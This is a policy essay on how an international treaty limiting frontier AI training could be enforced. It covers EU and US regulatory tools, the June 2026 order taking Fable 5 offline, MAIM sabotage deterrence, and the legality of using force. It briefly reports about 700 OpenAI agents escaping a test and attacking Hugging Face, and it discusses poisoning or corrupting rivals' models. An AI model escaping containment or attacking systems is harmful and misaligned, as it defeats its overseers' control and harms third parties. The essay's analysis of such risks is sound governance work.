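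The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with sales of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and a company that expected superintelligence to multiply its value might choose to pay the fine. Losing the European market would cost it more. But an American company could give up its European customers and keep training in the United States, where the Commission has no police and no control over the power supply.

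The Act also applies late, because it mainly regulates models on the market, whereas a treaty of the MIRI type would limit training, before a model has any users. This distinction became important after July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the EU would have no grounds to act against a forbidden training run until the resulting model left the laboratory.

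The EU has so far enforced its rules only by asking companies questions. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described investigations as a possible later step, although some newspapers had already called this an investigation. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). So a government can struggle to detect a violation even by a company it has the right to question.

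Starting with questions is normal for a regulator, and the Commission had held its powers for only three weeks when it sent the first ones. But ten weeks passed between the two rounds, enough time for 100,000 H100s to pass 10^26 FLOP twice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to use its whole range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to check companies' claims about their computing use, because the strictest duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves. That would take more people. One of the groups behind the letter, Pour Demain, had already found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

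American states have weaker tools. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of this size, and the law does not authorize anyone to halt a training run. Virkkunen said several states were also investigating the incidents.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

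In June 2026 the US government got a frontier model taken offline within about a day of receiving a warning. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On the night of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

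Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day. Officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but failed. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

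The government's directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

This was much faster than any of the responses to arms control violations. A government that moved this quickly could stop a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s before it passed 10^24 FLOP, but it could not stop a run on 100,000 in time.

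Turning off a public service is also easier than stopping a training run. Millions of users can see at once whether the service is gone, but to confirm that training had ended, someone would have to go into the data centre or at least watch its power use. The order was also not meant to stop training, since a rule about foreign nationals would leave an all-American team free to continue.

The legal basis was uncertain even for what the government did. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and they let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. But using a model over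 the internet may not count as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Another possible justification is that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review disputes this because the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models, not on particular answers.

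Anthropic might therefore have had a good case in court. It obeyed anyway, and had strong reasons to. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The company also had federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the share sale. A company that believed it was days away from superintelligence might have asked a judge to suspend the order and kept working while it waited for a ruling.

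On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

Whether Fable was dangerous is still disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in a post that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed only minor software flaws. It tested eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Although Anthropic ran these tests itself, they make the order look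 hasty. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government was fast partly because it skipped such checks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wants a statutory process with clear technical grounds. A law could provide both speed and fairness by letting officials order a short pause immediately and requiring them to justify it to a judge within days.

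### A promise instead of an order

Three and a half months later, the same administration settled for much less. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The signatories use "will" only for a commitment to meet regularly and set standards. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States writes that the committee's lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

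The accord does not have the force of a law or an executive order, and it does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep developing more advanced AI. On 12 June, Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed an order a few hours later, which suggests how much legal force matters.

| Measure | What it covers | Strongest consequence | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly models on the EU market | Recall, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not while the model stays in testing, on the Commission's reading |
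| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | $1 million per violation | No |
| US export-control letter | Access by foreign nationals | Criminal penalties | Probably not, if only Americans take part |
| White House Accord | Companies' own controls and audits | None | No |

The June order may still deter companies. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House. But it would deter a company only from doing what the company thought the White House disliked, and that might not include breaking a treaty.

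### When the government is on the company's side

A government may hesitate to punish its leading AI company because it sees the company as a source of growth and military power. It can delay an inspection or accept a weak explanation, letting a violation pass without openly defending it. The discretion that let Washington act against Anthropic within a day would also let it spare a company it liked. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, though an official told Axios that none of them reached the level of Mythos.

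The Chinese state can stop a powerful company, but its regulators would have trouble stopping one that the leadership wanted to protect. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the country's financial regulation, and the regulators were following the central leadership's wishes. Few governments could stop such a powerful company so quickly.

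Local officials are another obstacle, because their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. A city government proud of its AI laboratory might similarly help it hide a training run, even if the national government intended to comply with the treaty.

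An AI treaty that relied on an independent national regulator would therefore fit China badly. *A Narrow Path* relies on one that could shut down projects and dissolve companies. China's nuclear industry is a more promising model. Its regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors. Foreign inspectors at AI data centres could likewise catch a local cover-up, and the central government might even welcome the information. But inspectors could not make either the Chinese or the US government act on what they found.

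### When the company moves

A company that expects a shutdown could try to move to a country outside the treaty. It could easily take its models, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The chips are much harder to take, because running 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and few buildings anywhere have that much power to spare.

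The home government therefore has more control over the hardware than over the model. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the Fable order, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a fair objection to controlling software, but by the same reasoning, chip controls could slow down a company that moves abroad. The Biden administration briefly put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on its export-control list. Trump rescinded the rule, so an American company generally does not need a licence to send its weights abroad.

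The danger of a move abroad would depend on the new host. In a country without large data centres, the company would spend years building them, and the coalition could refuse to sell it chips. In a country that already had 100,000 H100s, the company could start training within days. The home government would still have power over the company's domestic assets and revenue, and over any managers who stayed behind or came back to visit. It could also make it a crime for citizens to take part in forbidden training abroad, as the MIRI draft would require. But once the new host protected the company, other governments would be dealing with a holdout state.

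### When the violation becomes the state's

A government can also take over a company's work by nationalising the company or giving it a secret military contract, though the company may not be willing. Bove recounts that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in early 2026 after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Domestic enforcement would be useless if a defence ministry ran a forbidden project, because the police would be guarding the data centre and an employee who told foreign inspectors could go to prison for revealing secrets.

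In most cases, it will be less clear whether a state is responsible for what a company does. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own agencies, for private bodies that exercise governmental powers, and for private conduct that it directs or controls. It also becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. But it held that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, and that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it.

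A forbidden training run could go through the same stages. If a company hides the run from a government that monitors its data centres properly, the company is responsible for the violation. Once the government learns of the run, the MIRI draft requires it to report and halt the project. If the government can stop the run but lets it continue, it has broken the treaty, even if it never wanted the model. If it then protects the project or uses the result, it becomes responsible for the run itself.

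Governments would argue about how long a host government may take to stop a company. A small state might need help to shut down a large one. The United States could hardly claim to need a month, since it got a model taken offline about a day after the first warning. The MIRI draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, which is too long when a company has to be stopped.

A treaty could instead require the host to pause a suspicious run within hours and settle the facts afterwards. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, five idle days on 10,000 H100s would cost $2.4 million, which the members could reimburse if the suspicion proved wrong. If the host refused to order the pause, the other members would have grounds to treat the case as a violation by a state.

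## Can AI limits be enforced against a nuclear-armed great power?

The United States or China may be the country that refuses to stop a forbidden training run. They are the two countries most able to build superintelligence and the main enforcers in the MIRI draft. Either could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. Article XII of the draft permits such an attack, but that doesn't make nuclear war less likely to follow.

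### The threat of mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the two powers can restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is a Meta executive. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

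The attacks escalate in stages. A state begins with espionage to learn what to target, then moves to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the model, poison its training data or make chips fail more often. The next stage is open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centres, which the three think are probably unnecessary. In the final stage, the state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

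Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI powers are already in this position. If a rival loses control of a superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a strong motive to interfere. They also have the means, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

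MAIM doesn't need a treaty, but it could help enforce one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." A later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), describes the threat of sabotage as a path to agreements that states can enforce. To make the threat safer, the reply proposes placing data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, allowing inspections, and telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack.

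MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, using weapons that would survive it, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a rival's AI project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses Cold War logic, because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike a nuclear-armed great power, could not destroy American cities in return.

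### Knowing when to act

A state that threatens sabotage must be able to tell when a project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues would have states act against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

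*Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published as its author's own view, argues that this red line comes too late and is too vague. Companies automate research gradually, so there may never be a moment when an attack is clearly justified. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, add that a state might hide a project underground or spread it across many sites.

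Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to follow the work. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

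Ambiguity works for a national blackout because such an event is rare and unmistakable. But AI companies automate a little more research all the time, so a rival would find it much harder to say which step had gone too far.

Inspections would help. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain them, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

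A treaty could break this circle by setting an earlier and clearer line, such as a limit on training or a duty to register chips. MIRI recommends this approach, with monitoring of chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. But an early line is harder to defend by force, because an enforcer would have to risk a nuclear war over a breach that did not yet threaten anyone. For example, a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would probably be harmless, since companies passed that level years ago.

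### Would an attack stop the project?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises with teams playing the United States and China, each side often sabotaged the other's projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

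Missiles may not be decisive either. Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated and that hardening it against attack would take time and money. An attacker might also claim to have planted hidden flaws in a rival's models, which would make the rival's armed forces reluctant to rely on them.

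An attack on data centers delays a training run longer when more of the run remains. Suppose a country has a million H100s, split equally among ten sites, and an attack destroys nine of the sites. A new run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 29 days instead of about three. A run a hundred times larger would take eight years instead of about ten months. An early attack on a very large run could therefore delay it by years, while a late attack, or one on a smaller run, might cause a delay of only weeks.

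Individual data centres are easy to hit. In early March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes fires, power cuts and failures that spread to banks, payment services, transport and food-delivery apps.

The strikes are weak evidence about deterrence between great powers, because neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons and Iran was already at war. Public evidence doesn't show that the sites were doing military work, and none has emerged that anyone was training a frontier model there. The strikes do suggest that an attack on a shared data centre would be hard to present as a limited attack on an AI project, because ordinary people would lose services they depend on. Building training centres in remote places would protect people living nearby, but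 those services would still be at risk unless operators ran them at separate sites.

Some RAND researchers want to make AI infrastructure harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that resilience would deter conflict over AI. Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and that the United States and its rival promise not to attack each other's. These measures might calm a race, but they would make a treaty much harder to enforce, because force works best against a country that keeps its chips in a few known, vulnerable places.

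### When is a strike worth the risk?

A threat is credible if the target believes that the other government would rather carry it out than do nothing. That choice depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the project, if left alone, ends in disaster for the other state, through either domination or loss of control.
- L, the loss from that disaster.
- s, the chance that a strike would prevent it.
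- e, the chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war.
- N, the loss from nuclear war.

The expected loss from waiting is pL. The expected loss from striking is eN + (1 − s)pL, because the strike may start a nuclear war and may also fail. Striking is the better choice if

e < spL/N.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to strike a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. The project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing that. If an AI disaster and a nuclear war each count as a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 20. A strike would reduce the expected loss from the AI project to 10 but add a risk of nuclear war. If that risk is 5%, the total expected loss from striking is 10 + 5 = 15, so the government should strike. If the risk is 15%, the total is 25 and the government should wait. The break-even risk is 10%.

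The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that would be worth accepting under other assumptions. All these numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

| Chance that the project ends in disaster | Disaster as bad as nuclear war, strike works 50% of the time | Disaster twice as bad, strike works 50% of the time | Disaster as bad as nuclear war, strike works 10% of the time |
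|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% | 9% |

The top row roughly describes a government that detects a small breach of a strict limit. It should not accept even a 1-in-1,000 risk of nuclear war to stop that one run, unless it expects the breach to lead to much more dangerous ones. It might reasonably expect that, because a treaty that nobody enforces may soon collapse.

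When a government can choose among attacks of different severity, its threats to use the milder ones are more believable. Suppose a covert cyberattack has a 5% chance of stopping an AI project and a 0.1% chance of causing nuclear war, while a missile strike has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of causing nuclear war. If a disaster caused by the project would be as bad as nuclear war, the cyberattack is worthwhile once the chance of that disaster passes 2%, and the missile strike once it passes 20%. A rival should therefore expect hacking long before missiles, but hacking is also less likely to stop the project.

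The target can also weaken the threat. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, which would raise e, and fortify its data centres, which would lower s. They note that under its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

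Nuclear weapons may also give the other state less to fear from waiting. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let one country disarm another in a single attack. The attacker could never test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and vary its delivery methods. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons would protect it from an American invasion even if only the United States had superintelligence, so China would have less reason to risk a strike.

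Nuclear weapons would not protect China from a system that had escaped everyone's control, though. If Fearon is right, the case for attacking a nuclear power's AI project therefore rests mainly on the fear of losing control. Karl Mueller, in a paper included by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly expected a rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still attack.

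### Would the United States or China back down?

Delaney estimates the chances of each step in a confrontation where the United States leads in AI. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

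The same estimates give a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States carries on regardless. MAIM would fail to resolve two confrontations for every three it resolved. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how dangerous the arrangement could be even if it worked more often than it failed.

The penalty may also be too small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. It may therefore keep going and hope that the attack never comes. Iklé made a similar point about violators who lose only what they gained by cheating. A government could threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

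Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might choose safer research methods if it knew which ones would provoke an attack. This would slow a race, which has some value, but a treaty that bans superintelligence has to stop the race.

Mazarr worries most that a government could start a war by mistake. Each side would study the other's AI work with growing suspicion, and neither would know when the decisive moment had come. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that MAIM reduces it by giving each side clear warnings and better information.

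That is a fair answer if the target recognises the warnings, but covert sabotage, the mildest kind of attack, makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise an attack as an ordinary fault. A company that blames a software bug will not realise that Beijing was warning it. If it does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country.

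### Yudkowsky's case for accepting nuclear risk

In *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued for running this risk. He called for an international moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed. The airstrike would be conventional, but he argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a full nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, and that preventing human extinction from AI should take priority over preventing such an exchange.

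Yudkowsky argues that many people would probably survive a nuclear war, but nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence. The third column of the table takes a mild version of this view, counting extinction as only twice as bad as nuclear war. The acceptable risk of nuclear war then happens to equal the chance that the project ends in extinction. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so he would accept a very high risk of war to stop it. Someone who put the chance at 1% would accept no more than a 1% risk of war. People who also count the loss of all future generations would accept a higher risk.

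One objection is that the relevant probability is for the particular project, not for superintelligence in general. A first run above the limit might be several years and many further steps away from anything dangerous, so governments could try sanctions or negotiation first. This is a reason for patience after an early breach, but it doesn't settle what governments should do if the violator continues.

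Another objection is that there may never be a data centre whose destruction would prevent the disaster. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. He could be wrong about the pace, and would be if AI systems began rapidly improving themselves.

Delaney shows why people who accept the same logic can still disagree. Those who think a nuclear war could lead to a nuclear winter that ruined humanity's future will put avoiding escalation first, while those who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause will put forcing the other side to slow down first, even with air strikes. Yudkowsky's supporters can add that a government known to accept the risk of nuclear war would rarely have to run it. But this works only if the other government believes the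 threat, and it would have reason to doubt that anyone would risk their own cities over a data centre.

### Fear of AI and fear of a rival

A government that fears losing control of superintelligence has good reason to enforce a ban and little reason to break it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game models to argue that shared risks of this kind could create conditions for cooperation.

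Enforcement matters most when only one of the two powers fears that superintelligence threatens humanity. A government that sees superintelligence mainly as a source of medicine, wealth and military strength will think a rival attacked its data centres to keep it weak, not to save humanity. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total dominance. The target of a strike would almost certainly see it as coercion, and the target's view matters most because it would decide whether to retaliate.

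Many leaders may fear a rival's superintelligence more than superintelligence itself. This gives a government a reason to enforce the ban against others and to break it at home. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted less than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

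An enforcing government might bomb its rival's project while protecting its own. To convince the target of its stated motives, it would need to keep its own chips under inspection throughout the crisis. That would remove one good reason for the target to fight back, though it would not guarantee restraint.

### Preventive attacks in the nuclear age

Early in the Cold War, Americans debated preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and later on China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually known as a pacifist, as one of several prominent people who discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell mostly urged something closer to treaty enforcement. He wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

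The idea of preventive war survived the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC-68, a major policy review completed that April, had already rejected preventive war. It predicted that American atomic bombs would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant.

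The Kennedy administration took up the question again over China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, while Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, and that an attack would probably only delay the programme.

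On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb but found from the fallout that it used enriched uranium, so an American attack might have hit the wrong facilities.

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons. During border clashes that year, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union, a superpower with thousands of warheads, had considered attacking a much weaker nuclear state but did not. There were many possible reasons, including American disapproval.

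*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, offers a general explanation using a mathematical model of preventive war. In the model, a state decides whether to invest in a weapon that would make it much stronger. If its rival can see the investment and would gain more by preventing the shift in power than it would lose by fighting, the threat of war should deter the investment without a war. If the rival can't see clearly, the state may be tempted to invest in secret, and the rival may mistakenly attack a state that hasn't invested. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active weapons programme.

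The model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for inspections, because better information makes both secret projects and mistaken wars less likely. But in the model, inspections stop helping when a war would do more harm than the shift in power, because a state can then invest in full view and nobody will attack. Nuclear weapons make war extremely destructive, so the threat of attack might fail against the United States or China even with perfect information. It would work only if the rival making the threat feared the American or Chinese AI project as much as a nuclear war.

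Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every attack. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024, and Ukrainian drones hit Russian strategic bombers in June 2025, without provoking a nuclear response. A limited attack on an AI project might not provoke one either. However, Israel and Russia could absorb those attacks without losing anything vital, while a government that believed superintelligence was days away might see the loss of its project as a permanent defeat.

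### Would China cheat while the United States complied?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy) that a treaty would bind only the United States. They write that "Beijing intends to cheat." In their view, American courts and officials would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so anything that slows the United States helps China catch up.

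The two also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can both write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people.

Part of this is persuasive. An American company that hid a forbidden run would worry about journalists, lawsuits and employees who talk to Congress. A Chinese company would have less to fear from them if the Communist Party supported it. Kreps and colleagues also include a paper in which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly, because inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware. Their proposal would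 not limit training, but it shows that some people who doubt verification don't want to race.

The prediction about China's intentions is much harder to support. Dodge and Hochberg base it mostly on China's record in trade and on cheating by Germany and the Soviet Union. They acknowledge that other countries knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond, so better enforcement might have changed that outcome. The Soviet Union dismantled its illegal radar when the United States made a new treaty conditional on its removal.

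American law is a weaker guarantee of compliance than they suggest. A president can withdraw from a treaty, as Trump did with the INF Treaty, or run a secret military project that no court hears about. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the United States would cheat too. The MIRI draft gives both countries the same veto over findings against them.

Dodge and Hochberg's view of verification is also hard to reconcile with their own plan. They say that computing time, models and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict export controls on physical chips, cloud access and even chips that China already has. The United States could enforce those controls only by finding out where the chips are and who uses them. Inspectors inside China would have a better chance of doing this than American customs officials. They are right that smugglers and foreign cloud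 services get around the present controls, but this is a problem for their own plan as well as for a treaty.

A treaty would not have to rely on Chinese goodwill, because if China cheated and the United States detected it early, Washington could cut off supplies, sabotage the project or resume its own. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to pursue its own project as fast as possible from the start. But if leaders in Beijing believed that an American lead would leave them powerless, that policy would give them the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and they would have no inspections from which to judge how much time they had left.

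## Is it lawful to use force against a violator?

Breaking a treaty does not by itself give other states the right to attack the violator. A government would need some other legal basis for bombing a rival's data centre. Legality would matter even if no court could stop the attack, because allies may refuse to lend air bases for an operation they consider illegal, and the target will find it easier to present its retaliation as self-defence.

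Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. A threat is generally lawful only if carrying it out would be lawful, so a government that tries to deter violations by threatening to bomb AI projects could break the Charter even if it never attacks.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on using force. A state may use force on another state's territory with the other state's consent, with the authorisation of the Security Council, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

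### When the violator has a veto

The Security Council's power is the broadest of the three. The council can act against any "threat to the peace", whether or not anyone has broken a treaty or attacked another country. It could therefore impose sanctions on a country that had never accepted limits on AI, and authorise force if it thought sanctions inadequate. Such a decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Even if the United States and China agreed that a third country had to be stopped, Russia, Britain or France could still veto the decision.

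The United States or China could veto any Security Council resolution authorizing sanctions or force against itself. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the council votes on ways to settle it peacefully, so an accused permanent member might have to abstain from a vote recommending mediation.

A violation is still unlawful after a veto, but the veto does not pass the Security Council's powers to anyone else. Under Article 53 of the UN Charter, even regional organisations need the council's authorisation for enforcement action. The General Assembly can hold an emergency session and recommend a collective response, but it can't order one. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that American operations in Nicaragua were illegal, and the United States vetoed enforcement of the judgment, as the lawyer Davit Khachatryan recalls in the Center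 for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*.

### What a breach does allow

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* counts violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose as a material breach. A secret training run far above the limit would qualify, while a late report on chip use probably would not. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may end or suspend it. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so if they all agree. Any single party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a bid for superintelligence would.

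Suspending the whole treaty would allow the injured state to start its own prohibited training run, the same remedy as in the INF case. But Article 60 also allows partial suspension. The injured state could keep to the training limit and withhold only what benefits the violator, such as access to shared computing.

The Convention's procedure is slow. A state must notify the others and normally wait three months for objections, or less in cases of "special urgency". An AI treaty could set its own faster rules.

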